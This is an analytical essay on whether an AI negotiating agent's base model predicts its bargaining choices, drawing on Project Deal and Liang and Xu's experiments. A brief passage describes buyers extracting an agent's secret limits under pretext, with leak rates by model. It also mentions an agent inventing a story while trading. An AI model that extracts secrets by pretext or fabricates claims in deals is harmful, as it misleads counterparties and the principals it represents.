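# Whether knowing an AI agent's base model is enough to predict its choices in negotiation and trade

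## What determines an AI agent's choices

An AI agent that negotiates is software built around a large language model. It reads offers, writes replies and can close a deal for its principal, the person or firm it represents. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate low-value contracts with thousands of its suppliers, according to Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Most agents run on one of a few models that anyone can rent, so the other party may be able to identify the model, run a copy and rehearse the negotiation beforehand. How useful the rehearsal is depends on what besides the model affects the agent's choices.

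An AI agent's choices depend on more than its base model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that bargained over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Suppose that in a sale like this the buyer learns which model the seller's agent runs on. She can run the same model in the seller's role and repeatedly test how it responds to an offer of $18,500. But she still doesn't know the lowest price the seller will take, or whether he has told his agent to hold out or to sell today. Somebody may also have trained the model further on transcripts of car sales, and a separate program may check every offer before the agent can accept it. Even if she knew all of this, the agent might accept $19,500 in one run and turn it down in the next.

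A party's reservation price is the worst price it will accept. Here it is $18,000 for the seller and $22,000 for the buyer. The $4,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from making a deal instead of not making one. At a price of $19,500, the buyer pays $2,500 less than the dealer would charge, so her buyer share is 62.5% of the surplus, and the seller gains the other $1,500. If the agents fail to agree, nobody gains anything.

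### Two meanings of "base model"

Researchers use "base model" in two senses. It can mean a model that has only been pretrained on a huge body of text and continues whatever text it receives, or one that has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which is the kind companies sell access to. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) use the first sense in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, where they mention earlier findings that base models give more varied output than highly aligned ones. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) use the second in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*. They define an agent as a base model paired with a system prompt, and their base models include GPT-4o-mini, a finished commercial product.

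From here on, "base model" means the released model, after the developer's own training and before anyone else's changes, because that is what the seller's agent runs on. The raw model from the first stage of training is called the "pretrained checkpoint".

Knowing an agent's model can mean knowing the model family, the exact version, the deployed service or how a single request was routed. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a paper on verifying which model powers a coding agent, separates these claims and warns that evidence for one does not prove the others. A buyer who correctly works out that she is negotiating with some version of Claude may still rent a different version to predict its choices.

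### The layers of an agent

A model's weights are numbers set during training. Given some text, the model uses them to calculate a probability for each possible next word. The software draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Adding anything to the text can therefore change the agent's choice, and so can altering the weights. The deployer is the person or company that configures the agent, and may be the seller or the maker of an app the seller uses.

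| Layer | What it might contribute to the car sale | What the buyer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | General habits of bargaining and arithmetic | Often identifiable |
| Fine-tuning: further training that changes the weights | Habits from past sales transcripts | Nothing directly |
| System prompt: standing instructions the agent reads first | Reservation price, target, manner, reason for selling | Nothing, unless the agent lets it slip |
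| Scaffold: software that supplies tools, memory and a sequence of steps | A price lookup; a rule blocking any sale under $18,000 | At most its effects |
| Conversation so far | Offers and arguments already made | All the messages, but no private notes |
| Sampling: the random draw of each word | Which of several likely replies goes out | Only the reply |

The base model is the easiest of an agent's hidden layers to guess. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that most relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. An outsider can therefore make a short list of likely models but can't be sure which one an agent is using, since nine of the 30 let the customer choose among models from different providers.

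Formal channels between agents reveal little about an agent's underlying model or system prompt. Six of the 30 agents supported Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different firms find and message one another. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes the protocol as treating agents as opaque, so that they can cooperate without revealing their memory, internal logic or tools. Each agent publishes a card about itself. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference lists fields such as name, provider, version, skills and authentication, but none for the model or system prompt.

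An agent's conversation can reveal its base model. White and colleagues generated 240,000 conversations, some of them about negotiation, with agents that each paired one of six base models with one of 40 system prompts. A classifier trained on word patterns and style identified the base model from a few turns of ordinary conversation 98% of the time. It had only six candidates to choose from and had seen examples of each, so 98% is a best case for a buyer facing an unfamiliar model.

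System prompts were much harder to identify. The same method could pick out a prompt only after training on labelled conversations for every candidate, and nobody has those for a stranger's new prompt. White and colleagues built a second tool that judges whether two conversations came from the same agent. On prompts that were not in its training data, it scored a true match above a false one about 77% of the time from a single pair of conversations, and 94% of the time with 50 conversations per agent. A buyer could use such a tool to recognise an agent she had dealt with before, but not to find out the seller's reservation price.

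A buyer might get an agent's system prompt by asking for it under some pretext. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain under privacy constraints, agents revealed the requested fact or limit in 2% to 56% of the episodes with such requests, depending on the model. So whether a system prompt stays secret depends partly on the base model, and a buyer with a copy of that model can at least find out how readily it tends to reveal such information.

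Outsiders mostly cannot see an agent's scaffold, because 23 of the 30 agents in the index were entirely closed at the product level. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that behaviours critical to safety come from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the underlying model. Although he was discussing safety rather than prices, a rule that blocks sales under $18,000 works the same way whichever model the agent uses. Deployers can also lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's sampling is. Haase and colleagues point out that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output, because of how processors split and batch the arithmetic.

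The buyer rehearses the sale by running the base model of her counterparty, the agent whose choices she wants to predict, with a prompt she has guessed. If her own agent runs on the same model, both the rehearsal and the sale are self-play, a negotiation between two copies of one model. If her agent runs on a different model, the sale is cross-play. Each agent reads the other's messages, so a model may well behave differently against another model than against its own copy. A rehearsal in which the counterparty's model plays both sides may therefore fail to predict how it will behave in a cross-play sale.

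### Averages, tendencies and single choices

A dealer who buys 500 cars a year from sellers' agents wants to predict an average price. Someone deciding whether to open with a low offer wants to know whether the model tends to concede more after one. Our buyer is considering a single Camry and wants to know whether the agent will accept $19,500 now.

A prediction can get the average right and still be of almost no use for a single choice. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 games of cross-play among fifteen agents. In each game, one agent asked for money and the other held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible. Holders gave away about $21 on average, but they gave nothing in 47% of the games and everything in 11%. Predicting $21 every time would therefore have matched the average but missed by more than $20 in well over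 half the games.

Knowing an agent's tendencies is not enough to predict how much money it will lose, either. Holders that refused the opening request more often lost less money over all their games, with a rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. But when Sadab and colleagues predicted each agent's average loss from its refusal rate, using a line fitted to the other fourteen agents, they were off by 14.6 percentage points on average. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, refused only 27% of opening requests but gave away just 10.8% of its money, because its first concessions were small.

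Single choices are hard to predict partly because of chance. Suppose the seller's agent, with all its layers fixed, accepts $19,500 in 60% of runs. Over a thousand runs, the acceptance rate will nearly always be within about three points of 60%. For one run, the best guess is "accept", which is wrong 40% of the time. Further study can't make that guess more accurate, because its accuracy depends on how far the agent's own odds are from even.

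According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more results shrinks the effects of repeated runs and interchangeable prompt wordings, but not the effects of the model and the temperature. This helps someone who knows the base model and wants to predict average outcomes. In bargaining, however, a seller's private instructions are the same in each of his deals, so they still affect his average after a thousand deals. Differences in instructions average out only across many sellers, and only if the prompt in the simulation resembles what sellers typically write.

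### What a share of variance means

Experiments on these layers often report the share of variance in outcomes that a statistical model attributes to one factor. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. In an invented example with eight sales, two base models each represent a seller under firm and under soft instructions, and each pairing of model and instructions runs twice.

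| | Firm instructions | Soft instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $21,200 and $20,200 | $20,400 and $19,400 |
| Model B | $20,600 and $19,600 | $19,800 and $18,800 |

The mean price is $20,000. Model A's prices average $300 above it and model B's $300 below. Firm and soft instructions move the price $400 either way, and chance moves it $500. The squares of these amounts are 90,000, 160,000 and 250,000, which add up to the total variance of 500,000. So the model accounts for 18% of the variance, the instructions for 32%, and noise between identical runs for the remaining 50%.

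The model explains 18% of the variance, but knowing it improves a buyer's guess only slightly. A buyer with no information who guesses $20,000 is typically off by about $707, the square root of the variance. If she knows the model and guesses its average, she is typically off by $640.

The model's share also depends on what the experimenter chose to vary. If the instructions had moved prices by $800 either way, the share would have dropped to 9%, even with both models behaving exactly as before. Shares from different experiments therefore can't be compared directly. Some papers, including Liang and Xu's, divide up only the variation their design produced and leave out the noise, which would make the model's share 36% in the original example.

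In the money-holding game, the holder's identity explained 47% of the variance in what changed hands, and the asker's explained 2%. About half was noise that neither explained. All holders had the same instructions, so they differed only in their weights. When Sadab and colleagues removed five unusual agents, three that almost never gave anything and two that they had fine-tuned themselves, the holder's share fell to 22% and the asker's rose to 4%. The holder still mattered more, but the size of its effect depended heavily on which agents were included.

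How much the model matters also depends on the outcome measured. Haase and colleagues had twelve models answer ten prompts about uses for a plastic bottle, a hundred times each. The model accounted for 41% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and the prompt for 36%. For the number of ideas, the model accounted for 51% and the prompt for 4%. The prompt's small share is unsurprising, since none of the prompts was about quantity. Similarly, if a prompt never mentions a price floor, the model's default behavior probably determines the floor.

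### Whether a shared model makes agents alike

Two findings partly support the expectation that agents on the same model will behave alike, but neither shows that the base model is enough to predict an agent's choices. Imas and colleagues call this expectation the "representative AI agent": if everyone delegates to a few models, the differences between people that ordinarily spread out prices should fade. White and colleagues' classifier recognised base models through 40 different system prompts, so some of a model's traits remain whatever the deployer writes. However, an agent can keep its phrasing while its price moves by $2,000. In the money game, where every holder had the same instructions, the rate of refusing the opening request ranged from 27% for some agents to 100% for others, which looks like a habit of each model. The game cannot show whether that habit would persist under different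 instructions.

The opposite expectation is that an agent's choices depend largely on its prompt. Imas and colleagues treat the prompt as an incomplete contract between principal and agent, because nobody can write instructions for every contingency and what people do write reflects their own skill, effort and biases. Agents on the same model would then differ about as much as their principals do. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) claims in its abstract that who designs an agent matters as much as shared information or code, and often more. MIT Sloan reports on an international competition in February 2025 in which entrants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Agents with a cold or ruthless manner tended to do worse, so instructions about manner alone may affect results.

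The two expectations are partly compatible, since a model could set the general level of prices while the instructions make individual deals vary around it. A third possibility, which Imas and colleagues take as their null hypothesis, is that sampling alone produces the variation, so identical prompts would have produced just as much. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing either the principals or the model that represents them while holding the other fixed, with enough repeated runs to measure the noise.

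## Project Deal: the same people represented by two different models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents traded the belongings of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran four versions of the market at once with the same people and instructions, but varied the model that represented some of them.

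### How the market worked

Sixty-nine employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered. Each had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adding what the person had earned from sales and subtracting what they had spent. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for each person's agent, so a prompt could include both private prices and instructions about manner. For example, one participant, Rowan, wanted his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

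The agents traded on Slack, the company's chat platform. Software picked agents in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. They haggled in ordinary language, with no fixed protocol, and could not consult the people they represented.

In two of the four markets, Runs A and D, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged their goods according to Run A, but they didn't know it was the real one until they had answered a survey about all four. The agents in Run A made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The four runs produced 782 deals in total, with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05.

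Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, some people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Nearly everything about these people was the same in both markets, namely their items, private numbers and instructions, so the difference between a person's two results reflects the effect of the model plus chance.

### What changed with the model

Opus agents did better on most measures. The table gives Anthropic's estimates, along with its two clearest estimates for aggressive instructions. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The ranges in the last column are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the p-values.

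| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect | p-value | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku | Deals per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Opus instead of Haiku | Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller | Price of the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer | Price of the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
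| Aggressive instructions to the seller's agent | Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Aggressive instructions to the buyer's agent | Price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

Two extra deals is a large effect, since the average participant in Run A took part in about 5.4 deals, counting each deal once for each party. The estimate comes from comparing each person's results in Runs B and C, so it rests on the people whose model changed between the two, roughly 28 by Anthropic's count. It may also overstate how many more deals people would make if everyone had the better model. When an Opus agent bought a good item, one fewer was left for the Haiku agents, which widened the gap between the two groups without adding to the total number of deals.

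The model's effect on the chance of sale just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is weak evidence that the model affected whether things sold, and it is not evidence that the model made no difference.

The price effects are about an eighth of the mean price. They are estimated from the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs, because items that sold only once have no second price for comparison. Anthropic cautions that it assigned the models at random but the deals themselves were not random, so if Opus agents were better at finding promising trading partners, the estimates overstate how much better they haggled.

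A seller's result also depended on the buyer's model. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, against $18.63 when Opus represented both sides. These are raw averages over the items that sold, so the $5.55 gap may partly reflect different goods. But Opus buyers also paid less than Haiku buyers for the same items. A buyer predicting the seller's price therefore has to account for her own agent's model, which she knows.

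### The folding bike

Anthropic's most striking example is a broken folding bike, which sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The buyer and seller were the same people both times. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent said it would pay up to $100 for any bike. The seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent pointed to the work the bike needed and offered $55, and they agreed on $65. The gap was similar for a lab-grown ruby. The Opus agent asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid it up to $65, while the Haiku agent asked for $40 and settled for $35.

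These gaps of $27 and $30 are each more than seven times the average effect. Anthropic compared 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, with Opus representing the seller in one and Haiku in the other, and found that Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011).

In these examples, each model also sold the bike only once. If the same Opus agent had sold it again, it might have got $50 or $80, and we can't tell from one sale. The $65 conversation in Anthropic's article comes from a market where everyone had Opus, so the two sales took place among different sets of competing agents.

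For predicting a particular price, the spread of the price gaps across those 44 items matters more than the average gap. An average gap of $3.64 with a p-value of 0.011 implies a standard deviation of about $9. If the gaps were normally distributed, which they may well not be for second-hand household goods, Haiku would have got the better price for about one item in three. The seller's model accounts for about 14% of the variation between the two prices of the same item. The other 86% includes all other differences between the two markets, such as which buyer turned up, which model the buyer's agent ran on, and the sampling of every message.

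Knowing the model would therefore help a dealer who buys hundreds of such items much more than someone who wants one ruby.

The participants' own judgements fit this. After seeing the results of all four runs, the 28 people who had switched models ranked the bundles of items their agents had bought and sold. Seventeen preferred the bundle from their Opus run and 11 the one from their Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345). On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, their ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Anthropic reasonably worries that people with weaker agents would not notice they were losing out, and a difference of two or three dollars on a single item would be hard for anyone to notice.

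### Instructions about manner and instructions about price

Some participants wanted their agents to be tough. One wrote that his agent should "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Another was selling to his coworkers and did not want them to think of him as a haggler. Anthropic had Claude read every interview and judge whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared the results of people who had asked for it with everyone else's.

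Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. The agents did follow instructions about manner, at least in their wording. Rowan's agent, for example, stayed in character both when selling a plush dog and when buying the bike. But the manner of the messages seems to have had little effect on the terms of the deals.

Anthropic concludes that "model quality mattered much more" than aggressive instructions, but the evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of sale (5.2 points) is nearly as large as that of the model (6.6 points). The main difference is that the estimate for instructions is much less precise. For aggressive buyers, the range of estimates includes a saving of $2.45, the same amount they would have gained from having Opus instead of Haiku.

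The imprecision comes from the study's design. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person's results under different models, but people chose their own instructions and kept them in all four runs. Comparing people who gave aggressive instructions with people who gave friendly ones therefore also means comparing different people with different belongings. Sorting everyone into aggressive or not also treats a mild request to bargain firmly the same as an order to lowball. Any interviews Claude misjudged would tend to make a real effect look smaller.

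Aggressive sellers' items sold for roughly $6 more than other items, but those sellers had also given asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. To allow for this, Anthropic measured what fraction of the gap between a seller's minimum and asking price the agent captured. The advantage of being aggressive then shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant (p = 0.275), though Anthropic oddly reports this result in dollars when the measure is a fraction.

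Participants' instructions about tone mattered little, but an instruction that gave an asking price was associated with a higher price. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that participants' negotiation instructions barely mattered, which is true only of the instructions about tone.

Anthropic did not vary the numbers at random, so it hasn't shown that raising an asking price by $26 would raise the sale price by $6. People who asked for more may simply have owned better things. The two averages may also cover different goods, because the $6 figure counts only items that sold, and some of the most expensive may not have sold. Still, it would be surprising if the numbers had no influence, because a seller's reservation price determines which offers her agent can accept, whatever style it negotiates in.

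If Project Deal is a fair guide, a wrong guess about whether the seller asked for toughness should do little harm to the prediction of a buyer who rehearses a sale. A wrong guess about his reservation price could ruin it, even if she has the right model. She can often tell the tone from the first message, and a listing shows the asking price. Rowan's agent even revealed its upper limit, but she can't rely on other agents to do the same.

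Knowing the numbers wouldn't be enough to predict an agent's choices either. The ruby's owner gave one interview, yet Opus listed the stone at $60 and Haiku at $40. Each agent got the private information in its prompt and had to decide how to use it. The two models appear to have used it differently, although with one listing each, some of the difference may again be luck.

Anthropic says its experiment is not conclusive about prompting, and acknowledges that the result is somewhat in tension with Imas and colleagues' finding that people's traits and prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

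### Two markets with identical agents

Runs A and D were, in effect, the same experiment done twice. In both, Opus represented the same 69 people with the same prompts. Staff could watch Run A on Slack but not Run D, and nobody could intervene in either. Any difference between the two markets must therefore have come from sampling and the random order in which agents took their turns.

Small differences of this kind can grow in a market. If an agent happens to get an early turn and spends $65 on a bike, it has only $35 left for the snowboard it would otherwise have bought. The snowboard may then go unsold, or another agent may buy it at a different price and have less to spend on other items.

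Comparing Runs A and D would show how well someone who knew every agent's model and prompt could predict individual deals, but Anthropic's article doesn't compare them. It gives the number of deals for Run A but not for Run D, and doesn't report how many items sold in both runs, how many of those went to the same buyer, or how much their prices differed. It mentions the second copy of each market only as a safeguard against chance differences when comparing Opus with Haiku.

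According to the published totals, the four runs produced 782 deals, and only 161 items sold at least twice. If each item could sell only once per run, those 161 items account for at most 644 deals. At least 138 deals, or 18%, must then have involved an item that sold in one run but not in the other three. The true number is higher unless all 161 items sold in every run.

This measure doesn't isolate chance, because about half the agents in Runs B and C ran on Haiku, and an item that sold only in Run A might have sold in Run B with a better agent. But the owners, their belongings and their instructions were the same in every run. Someone who had watched one entire market and used it to predict the next would still have been wrong about many of the deals.

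### How far the results carry over

Both models came from the same developer and generation, and Anthropic chose them to differ in capability. The experiment is therefore most informative about what happens when an agent's model is stronger or weaker than its counterparty's. It provides little evidence about equally capable models from different companies, which might differ in other ways, such as how readily they concede. Opus 4.5 was also out of date when Anthropic published the results, because its successor, Opus 4.6, had come out in February 2026, according to a March report on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026).

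The participants were coworkers who volunteered, mostly sold cheap things and would hand them over in person. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Asking an agent to be aggressive may achieve more when the other side is a stranger and more than a $12 item is at stake.

Short interviews probably also made the model matter more than it would for a carefully configured agent. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents had little information. One bought the person it represented a snowboard he already owned. Another invented a story about moving into a new home while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. A company that gives its purchasing agent target prices, fallback terms and rules for each supplier leaves fewer decisions to the base model.

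## Nine models negotiating the same supply contract

Project Deal compared two models from one developer, and every agent had different instructions. Liang and Xu gave nine models from three companies the same instructions and contract to negotiate, then varied the numbers in the prompt, the pairing of models and a few settings. Across 9,840 negotiations, the models divided the surplus very differently when given the same prompt. Changing the patience figures in that prompt also moved the division by 30 to 40 percentage points.

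Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older "baseline" model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). They did not test any Claude models. They kept the temperature at 1.0 and left out the approval rules and cost checks that a company would normally add, so the results reflect the model and the prompt with almost no scaffold.

### The contract and the cost of delay

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers, each with a short message, for up to ten rounds. Without a deal, neither earns anything. Both agents are instructed not to accept a loss.

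Suppose demand is high and the agents agree on 80 units at $43.50 each, or $3,480 in total. Demand varies around its average, so the buyer expects to sell about 76 of the 80 units for $4,561, a profit of $1,081. The units cost the seller $2,400 to make, so the seller's profit is $1,080. The surplus is $2,161 and the buyer share is 50%.

Each agent also has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which Liang and Xu call its patience. The agent multiplies its profit by this number once for every round after the first. If the deal above comes in round three, a buyer with a patience of 0.9 values its profit at about $875 (0.9 × 0.9 × $1,081), while a buyer with a patience of 0.4 values it at only $173. Both agents see both patience figures.

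An impatient agent loses more by waiting, so in theory it should settle for less. The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 how two perfectly rational parties would divide a known surplus under such rules. Whoever makes an offer has to leave the other party at least what it could get by refusing and making the next offer. Let δB and δS be the buyer's and seller's patience, x the buyer's share when she makes the offer, and y the seller's share when he does. Then x = 1 − δS·y and y = 1 − δB·x, which gives

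x = (1 − δS) / (1 − δB·δS).

A buyer with a patience of 0.9 facing a seller with 0.4 should get 94% of the surplus, or 16% if the two figures are swapped. Liang and Xu benchmarked their agents against an extended version of this solution that allows for the buyer's private knowledge of demand.

### Each model against its own copy

In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times. Liang and Xu ran 15 negotiations for each combination of two demand levels, two choices of who makes the first offer and four pairs of patience figures. The table gives the average buyer share, the same average when the agents could exchange only numbers, and how often one side accepted a loss when the agents could also send messages.

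| Model | Tier | Buyer share | Buyer share, numbers only | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Flagship | 37.9% | 40.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Mid-tier | 41.9% | 51.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Baseline | 39.8% | 64.1% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Flagship | 53.9% | 50.2% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Mid-tier | 51.4% | 45.9% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Baseline | 44.3% | 41.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | Flagship | 91.4% | 91.0% | 0% |
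| Qwen3-32B | Mid-tier | 66.8% | 60.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Baseline | 52.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The buyer share averages about 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu conclude that the provider predicts who gets the surplus better than the model's capability does. But the provider alone doesn't reliably predict a particular model's share. Qwen's shares run from 53% to 91%, and Qwen2.5-14B is much closer to Gemini-3-Pro than to Qwen3-Max. Guessing 70% for any Qwen model would be off by 21 points for Qwen3-Max. For OpenAI, a guess of 40% would be within about two points for all three models. Three models per company are too few to tell whether a company's next release will be close to its average.

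Some models keep their profile better than others when the prompt or the setting changes. GPT-5.2's average buyer share stayed between 36% and 42% when Liang and Xu removed the messages, removed patience from the prompt, changed how much the model reasoned, or doubled the resale price to $120. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 40% to 64% without messages and to 67% at the higher resale price. A counterparty who had measured both models under one prompt could reasonably reuse the GPT-5.2 result for a similar prompt, but would have to measure GPT-4o-mini again.

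The models also differ in how much they respond to information. In one variation, with an impatient buyer and a patient seller, Liang and Xu raised the probability of high demand they gave the seller from 30% to 70%. A seller who expects high demand should ask for more, and the buyer's share fell from 31% to 19% for Google's models and from 28% to 20% for OpenAI's. For Alibaba's models, it stayed near 70%. So a counterparty who knows the model may also learn which private information matters.

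### Patience in the prompt

In two of the four patience settings, one agent had a patience of 0.9 and the other 0.4. The table compares the average buyer shares in these two settings with the theoretical benchmark.

| Patience | Theory | Nine models in self-play | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | Three flagships in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 26% | 46% |
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 67% | 81% |

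Patience shifted the division in the direction theory predicts, but by a much smaller amount. Someone who knew the whole prompt and assumed rational play would have mispredicted the nine models' average by 20 to 27 points, and would have predicted better by running the model.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the variance in buyer share explained by four factors: patience, demand, who made the first offer, and the model's tier (flagship, mid-tier or baseline). Across 1,998 deals in which nobody lost money, the four factors together explained 15.4% of the variance, and patience alone explained 13.8%. About 85% of the variance was left unexplained.

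Neither the provider nor the individual model was among the four factors, so the 90% doesn't show that patience matters more than the choice of model. The flagship tier, for instance, includes both GPT-5.2, at 38%, and Qwen3-Max, at 91%. The difference between them counts as unexplained variance, along with sampling randomness.

By a rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations, differences between the nine models' averages account for about 20% of the variance in buyer share, and differences between the four patience settings account for about 10%. These figures cover all the self-play deals, including those in which one side lost money. Nearly two-thirds of the models' contribution comes from Qwen3-Max, and without it patience would probably explain more of the variance than the choice of model.

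The same calculation gives very different results by tier. Among the three flagships, the model's identity accounts for about 57% of the variance, and knowing it reduces the typical error of a guess from 30 percentage points to 20. The model's identity accounts for about 12% of the variance among the mid-tier models and less than 2% among the baselines. The baselines have similar averages, and their individual deals vary so much that knowing the model hardly helps.

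A real counterparty would rarely know the other side's patience. In the experiment, both agents saw both patience figures, so a patient agent could deliberately press an impatient one. If each agent saw only its own figure, impatience could affect the deal only through the impatient agent's own behaviour. Liang and Xu did not test this setup, which could make the effect of patience smaller.

Commercial systems may not use a patience figure. Liang and Xu note that products such as Pactum's instead give agents contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules. When Liang and Xu removed patience from the prompt and the payoffs, negotiations took 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 3.4 when both agents had a patience of 0.9. Buyers still did best with Alibaba's models and worst with OpenAI's.

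A deployer who sets a patience figure may choose one that doesn't match the principal's real cost of waiting. Liang and Xu calculated what buyers with a true patience of 0.9 would have earned under different prompted figures. Buyers did best with the true figure on four of the nine models and with a lower one on the other five. On GPT-5-mini, for example, they earned an average of $234 more at 0.7 than at 0.9. Sellers with a true patience of 0.9 did best with the true figure on all nine models. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three figures after seeing the results. Still, a counterparty who knew how urgently a firm needed its goods could not be sure what patience figure the firm's agent had been given.

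### Why a rehearsal against a copy misleads

A rehearsal with the seller's model in both roles is a poor predictor of the real negotiation's result. Liang and Xu paired the three flagship models with one another, each as buyer and as seller, and ran 240 negotiations for each arrangement. The table shows the average buyer share, with the self-play results on the diagonal.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
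|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Suppose a buyer's agent runs on GPT-5.2 and the seller's on Qwen3-Max. A test run with Qwen3-Max in both roles would lead the buyer to expect 91% of the surplus, but the real pairing gives her 66% on average. On a surplus of $2,161, she would overestimate her share by about $540. Across the six cross-play arrangements, predicting the buyer's share from the self-play result of the seller's model is off by 15.5 points on average, compared with 12.8 points for assuming an even split every time.

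To be useful, a simulation has to run the counterparty's model against the agent that will actually face it. Repeating the right pairing 240 times with the same prompts would estimate the averages in the table to within one or two points. In practice, the buyer has to guess the other side's prompt, including how patient its agent was told to be and any other private instructions.

Self-play results are misleading because they combine a model's habits as a buyer with its habits as a seller. Qwen3-Max concedes a lot as a seller and gets a large share as a buyer, so two copies of it reach a very lopsided deal. Gemini-3-Pro bargains well in both roles, so two copies of it split the deal almost evenly, although it took 66.7% as a buyer against the other two flagships and kept 47.9% as a seller.

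Liang and Xu's flagship results fit a model in which each agent adds one fixed amount to the buyer share when it buys and another when it sells, although they describe bargaining power as "relational, not intrinsic". These sums come within three points of all nine averages. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Max as the seller raises the buyer share by 25 to 32 points, whichever model is buying. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini-3-Pro as the buyer raises it by 11 to 16 points, whichever model is selling. Measuring each model in both roles against a few opponents might therefore be enough to predict the result of an untested pairing. Three models are too few to rely on this pattern, but if it held, knowing an agent's base model would be considerably more useful.

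Gemini's 66.7% also depends on whom it faced, since it averages 54.3% against GPT-5.2 and 79.0% against Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller of the three. Qwen3-Max did not buy from itself in cross-play, so its own average as a buyer was only about 60%. Yet Qwen3-Max got a larger share than Gemini did from each of the three sellers. It also took more rounds to do so, which these shares don't reflect.

Two models can get similar results against their own copies and still be unequal opponents. In self-play, the buyer's share was 38% for GPT-5.2 and 42% for GPT-5-mini. When the two negotiated with each other, the buyer got 35% if GPT-5.2 was selling and 52% if GPT-5.2 was buying. GPT-5.2, the stronger model, did better in both roles, as Opus did in Project Deal. But capability predicts results less reliably across companies. Qwen3-Max is Alibaba's flagship, yet it sold worse than either of its rivals.

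Even when both models are known, a wide range of deals is possible. Judging from the test statistics that Liang and Xu report for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, individual buyer shares typically differed from the average for that pairing by about 21 points. Some of this spread comes from differences in patience, demand and who made the first offer, so a buyer who knew these could predict its share more accurately.

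### Messages, reasoning effort and arithmetic

Liang and Xu repeated the main experiment without messages, so the agents could only make, accept or reject offers. The average buyer share hardly changed, at 54.8% without messages and 53.5% with them, and five of the nine models showed no detectable shift. The differences between models therefore don't depend only on persuasive wording, since they also appear in the offers the models make and accept.

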